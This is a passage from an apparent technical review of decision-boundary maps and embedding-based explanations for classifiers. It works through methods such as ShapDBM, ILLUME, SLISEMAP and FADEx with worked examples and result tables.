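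A pixel without a data point gets a code by interpolation from the data points. To move the surface, the user picks a place on the map and a target input. Let hₛ be the code at the chosen place and hₜ the code of the target. A pixel with code h at distance r from the chosen place gets the new code

h + α exp(−r²/2σ²)(hₜ − hₛ),

where α sets the strength of the pull and σ its reach. At a distance of σ the pull has 61% of its full strength, and at 3σ it has about 1%.

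In the three-feature example, the lost information is x₃. Suppose the code records x₃, the surface starts at x₃ = 0, and the user pulls the surface with α = 0.5 towards an input with x₃ = 2. The surface rises to x₃ = 1 at the chosen place and crosses the model's boundary, so a disc of class A with radius 1.18σ appears on a map that had only class B. The user has discovered a real class, but its round shape on the map comes from the controls, since the model's boundary is flat.

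At any one setting, the map still shows a single surface, and the user has to know which direction to move it. LCIP has so far been used mainly to edit images, such as making a frowning dog in a photograph smile, so it has not yet been shown that moving the surface helps analysts understand a classifier.

### Measuring what lies off the slice

Other researchers keep the surface fixed and add information about its surroundings. In *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024) describe a decision map as a slice of the classifier's outputs and add further views. In *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, Machado dos Reis (2026) argues that the map is misleading without these additions because it oversimplifies the model's behaviour. The thesis includes views of the distance to the decision boundary, the distance to the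 training data and the sensitivity to mislabelled examples, and uses the extended maps to defend a classifier against poisoned training data.

Measuring the distance to the decision boundary is the most direct answer to the surface objection. For each pixel, this distance is the size of the smallest change to the reconstructed input, in any direction, including off the surface, that would change the predicted class. On the one-colour PCA map, the distance is 0.5 at every pixel, so a boundary runs parallel to the whole map even though the colours don't show it.

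This view requires more access to the model than the colours do. The 2023 comparison calculated the distances with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that changes its predicted class. DeepFool needs the classifier's gradients, so the comparison used a logistic regression. The algorithm only approximates the smallest change.

### Mapping Shapley values instead of inputs

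Maps of complicated image data also break up into many fragments, a weakness that *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) addresses. For each input, it calculates Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the model's output by comparing the output with and without that feature across many combinations of the others. It projects these values, rather than the inputs themselves, with t-SNE, then trains a neural network to reconstruct the original inputs from the resulting positions. The remaining steps are the same as for DBM.

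ShapDBM is therefore label-aware, with the model's outputs as the class signal. If the model in the three-feature example returns the score x₃ − 0.5, the Shapley values of an input are (0, 0, x₃). The projection then arranges inputs by x₃ alone, so the map shows the boundary that the PCA map did not show. But the positions contain no information about x₁ and x₂, so the best the reconstruction can do is set both to their average values.

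The tests used a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on three datasets. They include SVHN, which contains almost 100,000 colour photographs of digits, and CIFAR-4, which contains the 24,000 images of aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships from CIFAR-10. Watkin and colleagues calculate map accuracy from predicted labels, so it measures agreement with the model, as data consistency does in the 2023 comparison.

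| Dataset | Accuracy of the classifier | Map accuracy, ordinary DBM | Map accuracy, ShapDBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

ShapDBM improved the map greatly on one dataset and made it slightly less accurate on the other two. The network classifies 95% of the SVHN photographs correctly, but the fragments in the ordinary map make it look very inaccurate. Fragments in other maps may be misleading in the same way.

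On CIFAR-4, Watkin and colleagues prefer the Shapley map because its regions are larger and better separated, but it gives most of the data points the wrong colour. Only 16% of the aeroplanes lie in the aeroplane region, and a large cluster of them lies in the ship region. A tidy map with this much error could mislead people more than a fragmented one because it doesn't look wrong. In early tests on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, the maps were less than 20% accurate.

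Poor reconstruction is a likely cause. The images that both methods rebuilt from their CIFAR-4 maps did not resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the aim is to explore the model rather than to reproduce the data, and inputs further from the data are more informative. But a classifier's response to a shapeless blur is weak evidence of how it treats photographs of aeroplanes, and the low map accuracy shows that its responses to the two often differ.

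The SVHN map led to a more useful discovery. The digit 3 occupied three separate regions whose pictures differed in brightness, and the digit 7 was split between light digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on light ones. Unlike the empty islands in the 2023 comparison, these regions contained real data that the researchers could inspect. They retrained the network after filtering the 3s and 7s to keep only the digits' edges, and accuracy rose by 1.3%. An earlier project that filtered every class had gained 0.65%. However, nobody knows in advance which new pictures show a 3 or a 7, so if the researchers also filtered the test pictures by their true class, the filter would reveal part of the answer.

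Calculating the Shapley values made the method slow, at about 21 hours for SVHN and five for CIFAR-4. A sample of 10,000 SVHN pictures took about three hours and gave a map accuracy of 86.2%, so the full dataset may not be necessary.

### Do people read the maps correctly?

The 2023 comparison, the two studies of surfaces and the ShapDBM tests all rely on calculated scores and the researchers' own inspection of the maps. None of them tested whether other people could read the maps correctly. In 2022, Oliveira and colleagues proposed studying the errors that users make when interpreting SDBM maps.

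The closest thing to a test is a geological case study, in which Wang describes an SDBM map of a classifier that infers how a mineral deposit formed from trace elements in pyrite. Pyrite from the Zaozigou gold deposit in China fell mainly in the map's region for orogenic deposits, which form during mountain building. This result agreed closely with evidence from dating another mineral. The specialists reached a plausible conclusion using the map, but they could also draw on their own knowledge of the deposit.

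A controlled study could use artificial classifiers whose true regions the researchers know. Participants would judge from a map whether two islands belong to the same region, or which of two inputs lies closer to the boundary. Some participants would also see the distance views, to test whether those views prevent the mistakes people make from colours alone.

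## Can an embedding explain why the classifier decided as it did?

Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant called Alice, and a plot places her in a cluster of other rejected applicants. The plot shows which people the model treats like Alice, but not whether her income, age or education led to the rejection, or which of them would have to change for the model to approve her.

An analyst could look for reasons by checking what the people in Alice's cluster have in common, but the model may not use the features they share. Most of them might be under 25 only because young applicants earn less and the model uses income. To test whether age affects the decision, the analyst has to change Alice's age in the input, leave everything else the same and run the model again. Here, a feature causes a decision if changing it alone changes the output.

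Nonlinear embeddings are especially poor explanations. In a linear projection, each coordinate is a weighted sum of features, so a viewer can at least work out why a point lies where it does. UMAP and t-SNE provide no such formula, and their axes have no meaning, since a rotated plot would be just as good. Piaggesi and colleagues call these embeddings opaque and conclude that they can't be used directly as explanations.

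Even a linear projection shows only how the features determine a point's position. Explaining the decision also requires relating that position to the model's output, which a surrogate trained on the latent coordinates can do.

### From latent coefficients back to features

ILLUME, whose encoder gives every input its own matrix, combines the two links. Once the encoder is trained, a logistic regression learns to predict the black box's class from the latent coordinates. If p is the surrogate's probability of approval, then

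log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σᵣ βᵣzᵣ,

where the coefficients βᵣ are the same for every applicant. Each latent coordinate is itself a weighted sum of the applicant's features, zᵣ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵣxⱼ. Substituting this and collecting the terms for each feature gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σⱼ ψⱼxⱼ, with ψⱼ = Σᵣ βᵣWⱼᵣ.

The number ψⱼ is ILLUME's importance for feature j. It differs between applicants because W does.

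For example, suppose the latent space has two coordinates, with β₁ = 2, β₂ = 1 and β₀ = 0. The table gives Alice's features in standard deviations from the average, together with her own matrix.

| Feature | Value | Weight in z₁ | Weight in z₂ | Importance ψ | ψ times value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Income | −1.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Education | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

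The importance of age is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.4) = −0.2, and the others are calculated in the same way. The last column adds up to −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% probability of approval, so the surrogate rejects Alice. Her low income accounts for the rejection, since her age and education both count in her favour. For another applicant, income might have a weight of 0.1 in z₁ instead of 0.4, and its importance would then be only 0.2 with the same surrogate.

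ψ can be read as a slope only if Alice's matrix stays the same when her income changes. In that case, one more standard deviation of income would raise her log-odds from −0.5 to 0.3 and her probability to 57%. In the earlier example where the class depends on the product x₁x₂, the weights (x₂/2, x₁/2) give z = x₁x₂ exactly. With β = 1, the importances at the input (1, 2) are 1 and 0.5, which rank the features correctly but are half the true slopes of 2 and 1.

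The weights (x₂, 0) produce the same coordinate but assign all the importance to x₁. Two encoders can therefore produce identical plots but different explanations. ILLUME penalises fast-changing weights, and this penalty is on average twice as large for the one-sided version, so training favours the even split.

A decision tree can replace the logistic regression, in which case the explanation is a rule. Suppose the tree rejects applicants with z₁ of at most −0.2. For someone with Alice's matrix, the condition is

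0.1 × age + 0.4 × income ≤ −0.2.

Piaggesi and colleagues convert such a condition into separate limits by varying one feature at a time. Alice's income could rise to −0.25, or her age to 4, before the rule stopped applying. The separate limits are easier to read but less accurate. An applicant with an age of 1 and an income of −0.5 is within both limits but has a z₁ of −0.1, which the tree's rule does not cover.

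The surrogate sometimes predicts a different class from the black box, so its explanation is for the wrong decision. ILLUME then uses the explanation for the nearest latent point that both models assign to the black box's class. A more refined version moves the input only part of the way towards this neighbour. On artificial classifiers, the surrogate matched 87.6% of decisions with four features and 73.3% with 64. At those rates, about 12% to 27% of applicants would receive an explanation based partly on someone else's data.

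### One map for everyone

ILLUME grew out of methods that use a single linear map for all inputs. Piaggesi and colleagues name two, T-LACE (2022) and CP-ILS (2024). Both take the classifier's decisions into account when fitting the map, and both search the latent space for counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that the classifier puts in a different class, such as "Alice with a higher income". CP-ILS also returns prototypes, or typical examples.

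*Interpretable Latent Space to Enable Counterfactual Explanations*, by Bodria, Guidotti and colleagues, describes the search step by step for ILS, a method closely related to T-LACE. ILS trains its own classifier in the latent space instead of explaining an existing one. The paper mentions using black-box predictions to build the map, but its algorithm fits the map to the features alone, and the paper leaves the use of labels to future work.

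With one linear map, each feature j moves a point in a fixed latent direction wⱼ. The search for a counterfactual runs as follows:

1. Group the latent points of the other class into clusters and take the nearest cluster centre c.
2. For each feature, find the change that brings the input's latent point z closest to c, which is wⱼ · (c − z) / ‖wⱼ‖².
3. Make the one change that ends nearest to c.
4. Run the classifier on the result, and repeat from step 2 until the class changes.

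Suppose Alice's matrix applies to everyone, and the nearest cluster of approved applicants has its centre at (0.5, 0.8). Alice is at (−0.7, 0.9). Raising her income by 3 standard deviations moves her to (0.5, 0.9). This brings her much closer to the centre than any change in her age or education could. The classifier approves this version of Alice, and the search stops.

However, with the coefficients above, an increase of just over 0.625 standard deviations would have been enough. The search overshoots because it moves toward the middle of the approved group instead of the decision boundary. This may help explain the results Bodria and colleagues got when they compared ILS with two other search methods on a credit dataset with 59 features.

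| Method | Features changed | Distance from the original | Distance from the nearest real input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILS | 11% | 2.94 | 2.62 |
| Gradient descent towards the same centre | 99% | 2.86 | 1.84 |
| Growing spheres of random candidates | 39% | 1.40 | 1.40 |

ILS changed the fewest features, which makes its results easier to read, but the people in them were the least realistic. In one example from census data, it changed the predicted class by changing only the person's marital status. That result may be informative about the model but is hardly useful as advice.

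Counterfactuals have an advantage over importance scores because the last step runs the classifier, so the analyst knows that these changes alter the decision. Counterfactuals don't show whether other changes would also have altered it.

With a single map and a logistic surrogate, every applicant gets the same ψ, so the method can't represent a model that weighs income differently for different people. When Piaggesi and colleagues tested a linear encoder, they multiplied ψ by the feature values to make the explanations vary.

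### What the model's outputs added to the explanations

Piaggesi and colleagues trained ILLUME with and without the model's outputs and compared the resulting explanations. They scored the explanations for faithfulness on the same 18 datasets as before, and for correctness on artificial classifiers whose workings they knew.

| Score | With model outputs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of feature importance | 0.656 | 0.397 |
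| Faithfulness of rules | 0.658 | 0.578 |
| Correctness of feature importance, 4 features | 0.588 | 0.603 |
| Correctness of feature importance, 64 features | 0.077 | 0.085 |
| Correctness of rules, 4 features | 0.531 | 0.523 |
| Correctness of rules, 64 features | 0.166 | 0.128 |

The outputs improved the faithfulness of feature importance a great deal and left its correctness almost unchanged. The two scores measure different things.

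Faithfulness is the rank correlation, across all pairs of inputs, between how much their explanations differ and how much the black box's outputs differ. It is high when inputs with similar outputs have similar explanations, even if those explanations point to the wrong features.

In an extreme case, a method could ignore the classifier's real reasons and still get a perfect faithfulness score. Suppose it gives two irrelevant features the importances cos b and sin b, where b is the applicant's probability of approval. The cosine distance between two such explanations is 1 − cos(bᵢ − bⱼ), which grows with the difference in probability, so the ranks match and faithfulness is 1. Conversely, if the black box is a logistic regression, the correct weights are the same for everyone, so all the distances between explanations are zero and the correlation is undefined.

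The outputs raise this score because of how ILLUME is trained. Its loss places inputs with similar outputs near each other and gives neighbours similar matrices, so their explanations are also similar. The increase from 0.397 to 0.656 confirms that the training works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are better.

Correctness is the cosine of the angle between ψ and the known list of importances, so a perfect match scores 1. The version without outputs does well partly because its surrogate still learns from the black box. Its encoder doesn't use the black box's outputs, but the coefficients β are fitted to them in both versions. With four features, the two surrogates were also about equally accurate, at 87.6% and 87.2%, so better placement of the points could add little.

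This may not hold for real data. On the churn dataset described earlier, giving the encoder LightGBM's outputs made the logistic surrogate far more accurate, and a surrogate that imitates the model badly can hardly explain it well. But nobody knows the correct explanations for churn, so this score cannot show whether the explanations improved. On the artificial rule-based classifiers, the outputs helped more when many features were irrelevant. With 48 irrelevant features out of 64, they raised correctness from 0.128 to 0.166.

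A correctness of 0.085 in the same table means an angle of 85 degrees, nearly as far from the right answer as a random direction. With 16 features, all of them relevant, ILLUME reached only 0.181. Its competitors also scored low. LIME, which fits a linear model to randomly altered copies of one input, fell from 0.420 with four features to 0.102 with 16. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, fell from 0.303 to 0.030.

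SHAP nevertheless had the most faithful feature importances on the real datasets. Its correctness may have been low partly because SHAP measures how much a feature's value contributed, whereas ψ is a weight, and a single reference answer can't suit both. Still, an analyst who chose a method by faithfulness alone would have picked one that scored poorly where the true importances were known.

Piaggesi and colleagues also measured robustness, which is how similar explanations are for close neighbours with the same predicted class. LIME scored 0.978, ILLUME 0.959 and SHAP 0.373. An explanation that never changed would score 1, so robustness is useful only alongside other evidence. ILLUME's clearest advantage is speed. After training, it took about 0.005 seconds per explanation with 16 features, while LIME took 8 seconds with only eight.

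### SLISEMAP: grouping inputs by the rule that fits them

ILLUME places the points first and fits a surrogate afterwards. *SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022) does both at once. It gives every input i a latent position and a simple model gᵢ, and places inputs close together when the same simple model works for all of them. For a classifier, gᵢ is usually a logistic regression on the original features.

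SLISEMAP minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · l(gᵢ(xⱼ), b(xⱼ)) + a penalty on large coefficients,

where l measures the error when the simple model for input i predicts the black box's output for input j. The weight aᵢⱼ depends on the distance dᵢⱼ between their latent points:

aᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ).

A simple model therefore only has to work well for points near its own in the plot. If Alice's model predicts another applicant's output badly, moving their points apart lowers the loss.

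Without a further constraint, the points could spread out until every input had its own model. SLISEMAP prevents this by fixing the radius of the plot, meaning the root mean square distance from the centre, at 3.5 by default. If three equal clusters sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with that radius, they are 6.1 apart. A point in another cluster then has only 0.2% of the weight of one in the same cluster, and about 99.5% of the total weight stays within the cluster. With a radius of 1, only 74% would stay there, so each cluster's model would also have to partly fit the points in the other two.

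Björklund and colleagues demonstrate SLISEMAP on 99 random inputs with four features and a black-box model that returns the largest of the first three and ignores the fourth. PCA plots the inputs as a shapeless cloud. SLISEMAP produces three clusters, one for each feature that can be the largest. The simple model in each cluster returns that feature, so the plot and the three simple models together describe the black box completely.

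Yet this plot would do no better than chance on decision preservation. The outputs have the same distribution in all three clusters, so if positions within a cluster are arbitrary, latent distance is unrelated to the difference in output. A plot can group inputs by how similar their outputs are or by the rule that produces those outputs, and the two groupings may be unrelated. The two loan applicants from the first section, whose risks are equal but have different causes, could belong in different SLISEMAP clusters.

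Applied to a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 3s, SLISEMAP found about four clusters. In one, the simple models separated the digits mainly by the lower curve of the 3. In another, they used pixels just below the centre.

To test whether other embeddings could do the same, Björklund and colleagues took the positions from each method and fitted the simple models afterwards. One test used a random forest that detects spam, on 1,000 emails with 57 features each. They counted how often an email's simple model predicted the forest's outputs well for the nearest 20% of emails in the plot. They set the threshold for "well" so that a single linear model for all emails would meet it 30% of the time.

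| Embedding | Neighbours predicted well |
|---|---|
| SLISEMAP | 91% |
| PCA | 36% |
| UMAP | 32% |
| Supervised UMAP | 31% |

The comparison favours SLISEMAP because it positions the emails to make these local models fit. Supervised UMAP's label-aware positions were no better than UMAP's for this purpose and barely better than having no local models at all, so grouping emails by outcome does not group together those classified for the same reason.

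SLISEMAP's explanations of the spam forest also compared well with those from LIME and SHAP. Its average error on the email being explained was 0.16, against 3.08 for LIME and 3.10 for the single linear model. SHAP's error was zero because its explanations match the output by construction. Explaining all 1,000 emails took SLISEMAP less than five minutes, SHAP 32 minutes and LIME 75 minutes.

For a new input, SLISEMAP searches for the position and simple model that give the lowest loss. To do this it needs the black box's output for that input, whereas ILLUME's encoder needs only the features. Testing SLISEMAP on new inputs is therefore less demanding than it looks, because the method is given the output it has to reproduce.

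Several arrangements can fit almost equally well. For example, an input whose first two features tie for the largest belongs in either of two clusters. Two versions of the SLISEMAP paper show how this could affect conclusions. Both fitted SLISEMAP to Boston house prices and found a cluster with an unusual rule. The preprint, *SLISEMAP* (2022), reported that industry lowered prices strongly in one cluster but had a weak positive effect elsewhere. The published version reported that additional rooms lowered prices in one cluster. The two findings may be compatible, but readers would draw different conclusions about the same houses depending on which version they read.

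The same group has since developed SLIPMAP (2024), a faster variant that uses a limited set of prototypes, so its running time grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of inputs. The group also applied the original method to physics and chemistry in *Using SLISEMAP to interpret physical data* (Seppäläinen, Björklund and colleagues, 2024).

SLISEMAP and ILLUME learn only from the black box's outputs on existing inputs. This avoids unrealistic test cases, such as photographs with random pixels replaced, but it brings back the problem of Alice's age. If age and income rise together in the data, a simple model can predict the outputs about equally well from either, and the penalty on coefficients may determine which one appears in the explanation. To find out which one the black box uses, the analyst still has to change one feature at a time and rerun it.

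### Explaining the position instead of the decision

Two methods from 2026 start from a finished embedding and work out which features determine where its points lie. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) approximates the projection near each input by a linear map, a matrix J fitted to the input's nearest neighbours. J predicts how the embedded point moves when the features change. The method needs no access to the projection algorithm, so it works for both t-SNE and UMAP.

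FADEx then decomposes J into perpendicular input directions v₁ and v₂, with stretching factors λ₁ and λ₂, where λ₁ is the larger. For a two-dimensional plot, the importance of feature j is

φⱼ = |v₁ⱼxⱼ| + (λ₂/λ₁)|v₂ⱼxⱼ|.

A feature gets a high score if it moves the point a long way and has a large value. A feature whose value is zero therefore always scores zero, even if a small change in it would move the point across the plot. On standardised data, every feature on which the input is exactly average scores zero.

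In the earlier two-feature example, PCA keeps x₁ and drops x₂, but the classifier uses only x₂. FADEx would give x₁ all the importance and x₂ none. These scores correctly explain the plot, but a correct explanation of the classifier would reverse them.

An embedding can be more closely connected to the classifier's decisions when it is made from the model's internal values. Meneses and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, took 512 numbers per picture from its last convolutional layer and projected them with t-SNE. For many pictures, the animal's face had the most influence on where the picture was placed. One cat was placed among the dogs, apparently because of its legs, and a few small clusters contained both cats and dogs behind wire fences.

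Meneses and colleagues suggest that these features resemble the ones the network uses to decide, but say this needs further work to confirm. The fences are a reason for caution because they determine where a picture lies even though the clusters contain both animals, and the network's final layer may not use the fence at all. An analyst could check by editing out the fence and seeing whether the predicted class changes.

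Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, train a neural network to reproduce the coordinates of an existing embedding, then apply standard attribution methods to that network. Their main choice is integrated gradients, which moves gradually from a baseline input x⁰ to the actual input x and adds up the effect of each feature on the way. For latent coordinate r, feature j receives

(xⱼ − x⁰ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂fᵣ(x⁰ + t(x − x⁰))/∂xⱼ dt,

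where f is the trained network. The result is a separate attribution for each coordinate.

In one test, Jung and colleagues explained a t-SNE plot of small digit images and compared the attributions with those of a classifier that was 99% accurate. The correlation averaged 0.377 per image, while two earlier methods for explaining embeddings scored about zero. The t-SNE plot used no labels, so the attributions probably agree because the pixels that distinguish digits also separate them into clusters. But a correlation of 0.377 means the two sets of attributions share only 14% of their variance, too little for the plot's to substitute for the classifier's.

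Jung and colleagues warn that a network can reproduce the coordinates accurately while using different features from the original method, and that the network's attributions do not establish causes.

An attribution to a coordinate can nevertheless become half of an explanation of the classifier. If a surrogate predicts the model's log-odds from the latent position with coefficients βᵣ, the chain rule gives the slope for feature j as

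Σᵣ βᵣJᵣⱼ,

where Jᵣⱼ is the effect of feature j on coordinate r. This is ILLUME's formula with the local slopes of the embedding in place of W. FADEx and MEDALLION estimate the effect of features on position, and the surrogate adds the effect of position on the decision.

The second factor can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a unit of income moves an applicant's point by (3, 0) and a unit of debt moves it by (0, 0.5), while the surrogate has coefficients 0 and −2 on the two coordinates. For an applicant with a value of 1 on both features, FADEx gives income an importance of 1 and debt 0.17. In the surrogate, income has no effect on the decision, and a unit of debt lowers the log-odds of approval by 1.

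FADEx's single score per feature can't be combined with the surrogate in this way, because it merges the two coordinates. But FADEx also returns the columns of J, which Meneses and colleagues draw as arrows on the plot, and these can be used in the formula. It doesn't matter that the axes of UMAP and t-SNE are meaningless, because rotating the plot changes the arrows and the coefficients together and leaves the slopes the same. The limitation is the surrogate's accuracy. If the embedding has lost the information that the model uses, as the PCA embedding has in the two-feature example, no surrogate can recover it from the positions.
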